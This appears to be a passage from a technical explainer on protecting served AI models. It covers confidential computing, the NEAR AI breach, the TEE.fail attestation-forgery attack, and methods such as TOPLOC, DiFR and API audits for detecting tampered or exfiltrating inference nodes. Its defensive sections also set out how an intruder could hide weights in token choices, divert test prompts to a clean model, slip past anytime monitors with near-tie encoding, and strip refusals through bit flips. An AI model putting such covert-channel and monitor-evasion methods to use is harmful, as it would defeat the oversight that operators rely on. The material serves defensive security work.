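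Complete isolation and strict limits on suppliers would also slow a company down, so it might adopt weaker measures and still call them SL5. Nevo argues that competition discourages any one company from spending heavily on security, and that a full-scale SL5 facility would need government support and tens of billions of dollars.

Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem of daily public use. Their draft is mainly for a laboratory whose most valuable models do AI research internally, and the public cannot reach anything on its protected network. Thiergart has asked whether a model at SL5 could keep answering requests at all. Inside a laboratory, most of a model's output can stay in the enclave, so the limit on outgoing data can be very low. A hardware limit also still works when nobody has noticed the intruder.

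Thiergart argues that laboratories can make attacks much more expensive, though supporters of SL5 don't claim that it would make theft impossible. Nevo wants the country to develop the option of SL5 now, even if nobody uses it immediately, because building it would take years once the need became urgent.

The case against SL5 is convincing for a model that serves millions of people from many data centres. It is weaker for a model that stays inside a laboratory, although even there SL5 depends on chips that are not yet available and staff vetting that may require government help. A laboratory could keep its most dangerous model in an enclave and offer customers a less capable one, but it would lose the revenue from selling access to its best model.

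## What does confidential computing protect on a compute node, and what does it not?

Storage encryption stops protecting a model's weights once a server decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing extends the protection by running the program in memory that the hardware encrypts and isolates from the machine's operator. This protected area is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code the machine loaded, so that remote users can check the code before sending the server a secret.

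### One private request

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design in which the developer first encrypts the weights with a key K and can then leave the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.

When a node starts, its security hardware measures each piece of software before running it, which means calculating a hash of it. The hardware combines these hashes in order:

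m_i = H(m_(i−1) ‖ H(c_i))

Here c_i is the i-th piece of software, such as the firmware, the operating system or the program that loads the model. H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any piece changes the final measurement.

The program in the enclave then generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. The hardware signs an attestation, a document that contains the final measurement and the public key, and the program sends it to a key server.

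The key server checks that the signature traces back to a genuine hardware key and that the measurement matches approved software. If both checks succeed, it encrypts K with the enclave's public key and sends back the result. The host passes these messages along but cannot read K, because the private key never leaves the enclave. The enclave can now use K to decrypt the weights. If someone had started altered software on the node, the measurement would have been different and the key server would have refused to send K.

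A user's application can make the same check by comparing the attested measurement with one it trusts. It then encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key and sends it. The gateway and the host handle only encrypted text. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back. Some services instead decrypt prompts at the provider's front end. The enclave still protects the weights in that case, but the provider can read the conversation.

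The key server is an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the administrator account of a company that keeps K in its cloud provider's key service. The attacker could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. For SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore wants the hardware to generate the key and keep it inside protected memory.

### The processor, the GPU and the cost in speed

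Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, available since the H100, extends the protection to the GPU. The processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU blocks the host from accessing GPU memory.

A confidential GPU needs a confidential processor beside it, and *C8s* (2026) explains that the processor anchors the attestation. The GPU also signs its own report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU and looks up reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report.

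*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential computing mode leaves GPU memory unencrypted and uses access controls to keep outsiders away from it. The paper's measurements fit this, because a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in this mode. Some other descriptions of the mode say that it encrypts GPU memory.

The delays occur when commands and data pass between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending the GPU one operation took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. Generating a token can require many such operations. In a simulation with about 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the operations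 into a single submission.

| Workload | GPU | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, SGLang as shipped | B200 | 35–39% |
| One GPU, tuned software | B200 | under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs, tuned software | B200 | about 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs, tuned software | B200 | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |
| Serving with vLLM | B300 | 13–27% |

The last row comes from Yin and Wang, and the others from Asad and Grunseid. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by turning off a scheduling option that normally makes vLLM faster. They ran most of their benchmarks only once. They work at Phala, which sells confidential inference, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so both teams have an interest in the results. But the two teams agree about the cause of the slowdown, and both report large losses with standard software as well as small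 ones with tuned software.

Faster GPUs make the problem more noticeable, because the calculations take less time while the crossings still take about as long. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites earlier losses of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one. An operator with a B200 or B300 can probably still reduce the loss to a few per cent, but this takes effort.

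### Which attackers it stops

If the weights, system prompt, template, token selection and filter are all inside the enclave, an intruder who controls the host cannot read or change them. Neither can a customer who has taken over the host through Rowhammer, unless the attack also breaks the hardware's isolation. An administrator also cannot read customers' prompts.

The infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the enclave, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's own confidential service. The operator can also see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they are for.

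Attestation also has a gap when several customers share a B300 server. The server's GPUs communicate through a switch that the host manages, and Yin and Wang found that a customer could not include the switch's routing, or the software that sets it, in the attestation. The customer has to trust the host for both.

### NEAR AI, November 2026

NEAR AI sells access to open models running on confidential hardware from Intel and Nvidia. When it launched its cloud service, it promised that neither it nor the hardware's owner would be able to access data. In November 2026, an intruder got inside the protected memory of one of its servers.

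*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how an intruder ran malicious code at NEAR AI at some point between 6 and 8 November. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights, which can execute the data it receives as code, the same kind of mistake as ShadowMQ. The function should have had an administrator password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. The only remaining barrier was the company's proxy, a program that receives requests from outside, and a bug in the proxy let the intruder's request through.

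NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (9 November 2026) confirms that the intruder ran code on one inference server and then reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. The intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users, including plan and balance information for some accounts, from a system behind Private Chat, a chat service the company had already begun to retire.

The intruder also got into 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use confidential computing, and retrieved their chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' access keys were visible in logs.

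On 8 November, the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI does not say whether the intruder did so. It found no sign of access to stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

The company revoked administrators' credentials and all active sessions, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and fixed SGLang on every inference server. The Block reports that the company paused access to its cloud service during the investigation. It also reported the flaw to SGLang's developers.

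NEAR AI correctly explains that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software inside the enclave. This applies to both weights and prompts. NEAR AI has not reported any theft or alteration of weights, and copies of openly available models would have been worth little. At a laboratory with secret weights, the same flaw could have exposed those weights.

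Attestation would not have revealed the problem. The hardware measures software when the software loads, and NEAR AI had chosen to run the vulnerable version of SGLang, so the measurement would have matched what was expected. Code that an intruder starts later does not change the measurement.

An outside developer, teemoon, came close to preventing the breach. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service and had been reviewing the company's published software. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them. But it missed both the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

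### When the attested code is the problem

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. Miller describes two other cases from the same month.

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. The Phala server that leaked was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller argues that confidential computing would have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly.

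Venice, another provider, had a weakness in how answers got back to the user. The enclave encrypted each answer with a key that arrived with the prompt but outside the encrypted part of the message. Someone in control of Venice's server could therefore have substituted their own key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, one of them by Miller, had missed it.

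Miller knows of only one professional audit of any of this software, a 2025 review of the dstack toolkit, which both NEAR AI and Phala use. None of the providers Miller looked at offers a bug bounty for this software.

An old version with a flaw can still be dangerous after the flaw is fixed in a new one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start the old version, which would produce a valid attestation. If the key server still approved that version, the attacker could obtain K and exploit the flaw to read the weights. The company therefore has to remove old versions from the key server's list as soon as it replaces them.

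### Harmful behaviour already in the weights

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave program is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, so its measurement is the same whichever weights it loads. An operator could also have the hardware sign a hash of the weights, but, like a signature on a stored file, this would not show whether the model already had a backdoor when it was signed. The enclave would still run a backdoored model and would keep outsiders from inspecting it.

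The hardware protects a model in the same way whether or not safety training has taught it to refuse harmful requests. In October 2026, for example, NEAR AI launched cybersecurity models with their refusals removed, and it advertises them as private.

Private inference can also make misuse harder to detect. If the provider cannot read prompts, a safety classifier that needs to read them must also run inside an enclave. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) suggests, as a possible future feature, that the protected loader could refuse to run any request without a safety classifier's signature. Unlike on an ordinary node, an intruder who controlled the rest of the server could then not skip the classifier without access to the signing key.

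### Reading the memory bus

Confidential computing encrypts the data that a processor and its memory modules exchange over a set of wires called the memory bus, but someone with physical access to the server can still record the encrypted data. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues announced an attack of this kind on current Intel and AMD servers, which they describe in *TEE.fail* (2026). They built an interposer, a device that taps the connection to a memory module, for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

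The attack relies on a weakness in how these servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who cannot decrypt anything can still recognise repeats.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations. Intel's software computes each signature using a secret random number k. To save time, it splits k into short chunks and looks each one up in a table. Suppose each chunk has two bits, so the table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the software fills the table. If the software then reads the fourth, second and first entries, the attacker can tell that the chunks are 11, 01 and 00.

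In the standard signature scheme, knowing k is enough to find the private key d. A signature consists of two public numbers, a and b, which satisfy

b = k⁻¹(z + a·d) mod n

where z is a hash of the signed message and n is a fixed public number. Rearranging gives

d = a⁻¹(b·k − z) mod n

Everything on the right is now known, and the researchers needed to observe only one signature.

With the stolen key, they could sign an attestation for any software, even on a machine with no protection at all. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that one of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run a chatbot's software outside any enclave and still pass both Intel's and Nvidia's checks.

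A thief therefore doesn't need to touch the victim's server. They could extract a key from their own machine, use it to forge an attestation and ask the victim's key server for K. If the key server accepted any genuine Intel processor, it would release K, and the thief could decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights.

The attack requires physical access to one suitable machine and control of its operating system's kernel. It takes about 15 minutes according to the same article on permissionless TEEs, and three minutes according to Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

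### The vendors' response

Intel and AMD both say their products do not protect against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on older memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access, though Intel disclosed in 2021 that this protection is limited. Services have promised their customers more protection than the chip makers do. NEAR AI claimed that even the hardware's owner could not see the data, which was too strong because the owner is the person best placed to install an interposer.

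The attack is less of a threat to a laboratory that rents servers in a guarded data centre, because it requires a dishonest employee or a break-in. It would still matter at SL4 and SL5, the highest security levels, for which RAND wants enclaves that resist physical attacks. Current server processors don't meet that condition.

Intel told the researchers that updating a processor's internal code cannot change how the processor encrypts memory. Intel also said that a mode on recent Xeon processors that detects altered memory can help against Battering RAM, which redirects memory addresses. TEE.fail, however, only needs to read memory.

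The practical fix is to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues report that services have begun to verify that a processor is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only processors they know are in safe places. A key server that did this would reject an attestation signed with a key from a thief's own machine, but it would not stop someone inside the data centre.

### Attacks by the host itself

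A compromised host is the most important attacker for confidential computing to stop, so software attacks weaken the case for it more than attacks that require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. A malicious host interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic during startup. The host can then read and write the protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. The attack succeeded every time and needed neither physical access nor any code inside the victim's virtual machine.

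*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but a key server that still accepts its attestations could be accepting forged ones.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host can infer secrets on Intel processors by watching which parts of memory a protected program uses. Intel says developers can prevent this by writing the program so that its memory accesses do not depend on secret data. This is standard practice in cryptographic software but would be hard to do for a whole inference engine.

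Confidential computing still makes the weights harder to read. An attacker who takes over a host with no enclave can read them immediately, while one facing an up-to-date enclave needs a flaw in the hardware or in the protected program. But a valid attestation does not prove that nobody else can read the memory.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider learns very little from an attested measurement unless they can connect it to code that someone has inspected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which produce exactly the same program no matter who compiles the source code. One party publishes the compiled program, and the others compile the source themselves and check that the results match. Without this check, the server may be running something other than the code people inspected.

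Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple committed to publishing the software for every production version and recording its measurements in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. A user's device sends its request only to servers whose attested software appears in the log, so Apple can't easily route one user's requests to a special version of the software without leaving a public record. Outsiders can examine the published programs, but they have the source code for only some parts and have to trust Apple's hardware.

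NEAR AI publishes more of its software. Anyone can read the code, component list and deployment settings of its confidential service, and can request attestations from the Intel and Nvidia hardware. This openness let teemoon find that a password was missing, but an attacker could have read the same settings.

Other companies focus on making the check easy. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Intel's attestation service examines the evidence, so a customer can see the result before sending any data. Google Cloud offers software that an application can use to verify the enclave and then encrypt its prompts. Both help a customer confirm that the expected program is running, but the customer still needs a reason to trust that program.

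Anthropic's 2025 design focuses more on protecting weights and gives outsiders less to verify. Most of the inference server stays outside the protected part, where engineers can change it often. A small loader on a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires that several engineers have reviewed the code. If the loader works correctly, an intruder in the rest of the server cannot read the weights.

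Some of the accelerators Anthropic uses could not share encrypted memory with a processor, so the design relies on the cloud providers to secure their buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. A key server determines which loaders to trust. Anthropic was exploring ways for other organisations to check the code and run their own key servers, which would give them a say in what runs. It presented all of this as early research and did not promise a product.

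OpenAI has also published a paper on private inference, and Miller reports that in November 2026 the company said it was testing the technology. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a 70% chance that both companies will launch such a service by mid-2027.

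## How can an operator or a user tell that a served model has been tampered with?

An attestation describes the software that a machine loaded, so it stays the same if an intruder later alters the model in memory. Someone has to check the running model to detect the change. An operator can hash the weights in memory, ask the model test questions with known answers, or recompute a sample of its real answers on a trusted machine. A customer who can only send requests can still ask test questions but can't hash the weights.

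### Hashing the weights in memory

An operator can check for tampering by hashing the weights just after loading a clean file, hashing them again at intervals and comparing the results. This check can catch a single flipped bit as easily as a complete replacement, and it can also catch a change that affects the model only when a secret trigger is present.

A full hash reads every weight, which takes memory bandwidth away from the model, so an operator would probably run it only occasionally. If an intruder alters the weights just after one check, the hash won't reveal the change until the next. Researchers have therefore designed lighter checks. Liu and Chen cite RADAR (2021) and NeuroPots (2023), which look for bit flips while a neural network runs. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a way to detect flips in language models and recover from them quickly.

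A matching hash doesn't verify the rest of the serving stack, such as the arithmetic library that GPUBreach altered. The check also proves little on a node that the intruder controls. The correct hash is the same every time, so the intruder can report it without hashing the weights being served. The operator could send a new random number N with each check and ask for H(N ‖ θ), which nobody can calculate in advance. But the intruder can keep a clean copy of the weights on disk, hash that copy and continue to serve the altered one. Hashing is more useful against someone who can flip bits through Rowhammer but doesn't control the checking program.

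### Asking questions with known answers

In the experiments by Coalson and colleagues, bit flips raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered from 1.3% to 86.8%. The altered model therefore refuses a random harmful request with probability 1 − 0.868 = 0.132. If the operator sends five independent requests, the chance that it refuses them all is

0.132⁵ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. False alarms are a bigger problem, because the unaltered model answers at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.987⁵, or about 6%. An operator who tests every hour would get a false alarm more than once a day. Requiring more than one harmful answer largely solves this.

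| Rule for raising an alarm | Unaltered model sets it off | Altered model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 harmful answer in 5 | 6.3% | 0.004% |
| At least 2 in 5 | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| At least 3 in 10 | 0.02% | 0.0003% |

These figures assume the operator picks new prompts at random each time. Repeating the same five would add little, since the altered model might happen to refuse those five.

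The test does not detect a model altered to respond to the secret triggers described earlier. Without the trigger, the altered model answers 1.3% of harmful requests, so it refuses all five test prompts 94% of the time, the same as the clean model. Sending a thousand more prompts would not help. Guessing the trigger is also infeasible, since even a three-word phrase drawn from a list of 10,000 words has a trillion possibilities.

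Tampering that affects only a few chosen prompts is nearly as hard to find. If it affects one request in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and then has to recognise that the answer is wrong.

An intruder in the serving stack can also detect the tests and send them to a clean copy of the model. The tests are easy to detect if they come from an internal account, arrive at the same time each day or use prompts from a published benchmark. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a similar trick by a dishonest provider, who trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one on the questions that auditors use to identify models. The provider can repeat the training when the auditors change their questions.

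Operators can make tests harder to spot by sending varied prompts from ordinary-looking accounts. But an intruder who wants harmful answers only for themselves can limit the tampering to their own account, and tests from other accounts won't detect it.

### Recomputing real answers

In recomputation, the operator records real requests and answers, picks some at random and runs them through a clean copy of the model on a trusted machine. If the clean model would not have given the recorded answer, something is wrong. The operator doesn't need to guess a trigger, because the attacker's own request contains it.

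Randomly checking a served model's answers requires a sample large enough to include an altered one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if 1% of answers are bad, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one. If only one answer in a million is bad, the same chance requires about 4.6 million checks.

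What the comparison can detect also depends on what the operator records. If the trusted machine starts from the user's original request and adds its own clean system prompt and template, the comparison covers s, T, θ and D. If it starts from the token sequence that the node prepared, it will reproduce the effects of a poisoned template, so the comparison won't reveal the poisoning. Either way, the comparison will miss a backdoor that was already in the supposedly clean copy.

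### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that haven't been tampered with can give different answers to the same request because computers round numbers. In a format that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on its hardware, its software and how many requests it is processing at once.

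The differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and all the text that follows may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the most likely token was always chosen.

A verifier therefore feeds the request and the recorded answer through the model together instead of generating a new answer. A single pass gives the model's prediction at every position. Each prediction is based on the recorded text before it, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect later predictions. This is also several times more efficient than generating the answer.

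Some newer methods are designed to make the comparison exact. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software versions and the type of GPU, and uses arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on how many requests run together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) instead predicts the GPU's rounding with a program that runs on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia GPU. Both approaches require detailed knowledge of the serving setup, so a provider with many kinds of hardware may still need a method that tolerates small differences.

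### TOPLOC and DiFR

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares activations instead of words. Rounding mostly affects small values, so the server records only the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have the wrong exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

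In tests of TOPLOC, at most 28 exponents differed between honest machines with different GPUs and software. Secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and using a different model changed nearly all of them. TOPLOC raised no false alarms and missed no changes in these tests. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it to randomly check answers from untrusted machines that contributed to training a model, and penalized failures.

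TOPLOC's clear margins come from fairly large changes, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning or a minor prompt change is much harder to detect. TOPLOC also doesn't check how the server chose the tokens, so an intruder could generate the answer with an altered model, run the finished text through a clean one and submit the clean model's activations.

Token-DiFR, the main method from Karvonen and colleagues, closes that gap by checking the choice of tokens. Many inference engines choose a token by adding a random number g_i to each token's score ℓ_i and taking the largest total,

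z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

where T here is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The random numbers come from a seed. A verifier with the same seed can regenerate them, find the token t̂ that it would have chosen, and compare it with the token t* that the server sent:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

If the server's token matches the verifier's, δ is zero. Rounding could explain why the server chose "Sure" if the verifier's totals are 9.02 for "Sorry" and 9.01 for "Sure", but almost certainly not if they are 9 and 2.

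Over 98% of tokens matched on untampered machines. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Token-DiFR distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the engine's cache alone typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On a mixture of hardware, the standard score did not detect the smallest changes to one 30-billion-parameter model, but giving more weight to rare large gaps fixed this.

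A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the server chose the tokens.

None of these experiments tested a model with its refusals removed. Token-DiFR should easily detect this change in an answer to a harmful request, because the clean model would very likely have begun with a refusal. On ordinary requests, the two models may predict nearly all the same tokens, so the operator would probably need many more tokens to detect the change.

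The same checks can catch accidental errors. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a node can smuggle out the model's weights in its answers. Wherever two next tokens are plausible, the intruder can choose one to encode a 0 or the other to encode a 1. The answers still read normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary account collects the bits.

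Rinberg and colleagues use recomputation to shrink this channel. The API gateway records every request, answer and seed, and a separate server checks a random sample. For each token, it estimates how likely rounding is to have made the seed produce that token. If A is the set of tokens the check would accept at some position, an intruder who wants to avoid detection can send at most

log₂|A|

bits there. Where the seed allows only one token, this is log₂ 1 = 0. In the experiments, about 2% of positions allowed more than one. If each of those allowed two, the average would be 0.02 bits per token. An unchecked server with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could send 17.

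The measured limit is looser than this simple estimate. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5% of the original, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends about a terabyte of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions.

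The estimate assumes that the thief can't compress the weights. If the thief could compress them from 8 bits each to 1.15, as in the compression experiments described earlier, the 200 days would fall to about 29.

### Catching a slow leak without constant false alarms

Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows why this is difficult. On four honest models, 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. If the alarm went off at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous, it flagged at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers and missed every run by an intruder who didn't know the seeds.

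The new method adds up weak evidence. Let A_j be 1 if answer j contains a mismatch with a gap above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Let q be a cautious estimate of how often this happens on an honest server. The evidence M starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A_j − q)

where λ depends only on earlier answers. Suppose q = 0.1 and λ = 5. A mismatch multiplies M by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so M has no tendency to grow. Under these conditions, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven thresholds and allows for errors in estimating q, which brings the guaranteed limit on false alarms to 1%.

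The monitor caught every run by an intruder who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seeds could hide bits only in near-ties, where mismatches are common even without tampering. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

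The monitor can slow the theft of a large model but cannot protect small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, an intruder would need nearly three years to steal a terabyte of weights through a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, but could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 30 answers of the length used in the experiment. The simulated accomplice needed token probabilities along with each answer. Some leading companies' APIs don't provide these, but an intruder could use a slower code that works without them.

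### What recomputation has to trust

Recomputation can reveal tampering on a compromised node only if the node has no control over the evidence. An intruder who writes the log could record a harmless answer and send the customer a different one. A gateway outside the intruder's control should therefore record the responses sent to customers, in a log the intruder can't edit later. Storing hashes of the records on several independent systems makes later edits easier to detect.

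The intruder must also be unable to predict which answers the operator will check, or they could misbehave only in the others. They must not be able to choose the seeds either. If they could, they could generate about 256 unaltered answers to one request and send the one whose hash begins with the eight bits they want to leak, and every token in it would pass the check.

The verifier needs a copy of the model and software that the intruder has not altered. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on isolated machines, perhaps with separate staff. The verifier only has to report a verdict, so the operator can restrict its outgoing data far more tightly than a public service's. It can also use simpler and slower software because no customer is waiting for its output.

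### Testing a model through its API

A customer can test statistically whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, answers from 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. The test doesn't show why answers differ, and providers often compress or fine-tune a model for ordinary commercial reasons.

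Small or occasional changes are harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that none of the methods tested could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a provider replaced only a fifth of the answers, the test by Gao and colleagues detected this only slightly more often than its false-alarm rate of 5%.

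Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The customer runs that model locally and gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

s_t measures how unlikely token t is under the advertised model, H_t is the expected value of s_t at that point, and σ_t² is its variance. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for temperature. It then counts the answers that score above 3 and compares that count with the count expected from an honest provider.

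An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, while two older tests never did in the settings where the researchers compared them. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, so it may be able to detect some altered prompts.

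The test was least reliable when the substitute was a close relative of the advertised model. In one experiment, the previous version of Qwen wrote a quarter of the answers, and the test detected it only 7% of the time. A copy of the advertised model with its refusals removed might be even harder to detect with ordinary prompts. Harmful prompts should reveal the difference, but a customer who sends many of them may lose their account.

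All of these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, or at least answers from one. Recomputing a closed model's answer also requires its weights, the full context and the seed, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a customer never has these. A signed receipt from the provider doesn't help much, because it comes from the party the customer is trying to check.

A provider can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. FlashProve is much faster, but it still takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary server does to read the same text. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, so rounding on an honest server can make a proof impossible.

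*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation needed by proving only a few answers. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary customer requests and demands proofs after the answers arrive, so the provider can't prepare for the test. The proofs measure how far the answers are from the claimed model's predictions, which allows for rounding differences. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds less than 1% to the provider's running time for Llama 2 and doesn't require the customer to rerun the model.

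## Which defence belongs at which layer?

An operator has to choose defences for each kind of access an attacker might gain, because a defence against one attack may not stop another. Recomputing a model's answers can reveal that someone has altered the model, but it doesn't prevent password theft. An egress limit slows the theft of weights but doesn't stop an intruder from overwriting them.

Three parties may have to run these defences: the developer that trained the model, the cloud provider that owns the machines, and the deploying company that offers the model to users. OpenAI and Anthropic are each the developer and the deploying company for their own services.

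| Attacker's access | What safety training still does | Defence that acts first | Defence that limits damage | Who must run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Refuses most harmful requests | Refusal training | Safety classifier on requests and answers | Developer for training, deploying company for the classifier |
| Stolen credentials | Refuses as it would for the account's owner | Strong login, keys with few permissions | Usage limits, alerts, quick cancellation of keys | Deploying company, and any customer that holds keys |
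| Copied weights | Refuses until the attacker edits the copy | Access controls, encrypted storage | Egress limit during the theft, filtered training data afterwards | Developer, with the cloud provider for buildings and hardware |
| Altered weights | Little or nothing, depending on the change | Signed files, two-person approval for changes, ECC | Hash checks, recomputation, a clean copy to restore | Deploying company, with the cloud provider for memory |
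| Altered software | Resists some changed prompts, but not a replaced model | Security updates, review of code and templates | Recomputation from the user's original request, outside filter | Deploying company |
| Control of the node | Nothing the operator can rely on | Confidential computing, isolation from other programs | Filters, logs and tool permissions on other machines | Cloud provider for hardware, deploying company for the rest |

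A company that deploys an open model can ignore the row on copied weights, because anyone can download the model's weights. It still has to protect its own copy from tampering, and the model's developer is unlikely to notice if that protection fails.

Responsibility is hardest to assign where one party's defence depends on another's. NEAR AI's servers had confidential-computing hardware from Intel and Nvidia, but the intruder got in because NEAR AI had not set a password. At Fireworks, the second intrusion came through a cloud provider. The parties can agree by contract who has to fix such a problem, but the deploying company's users suffer whoever is responsible.

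### One intruder and two safeguards

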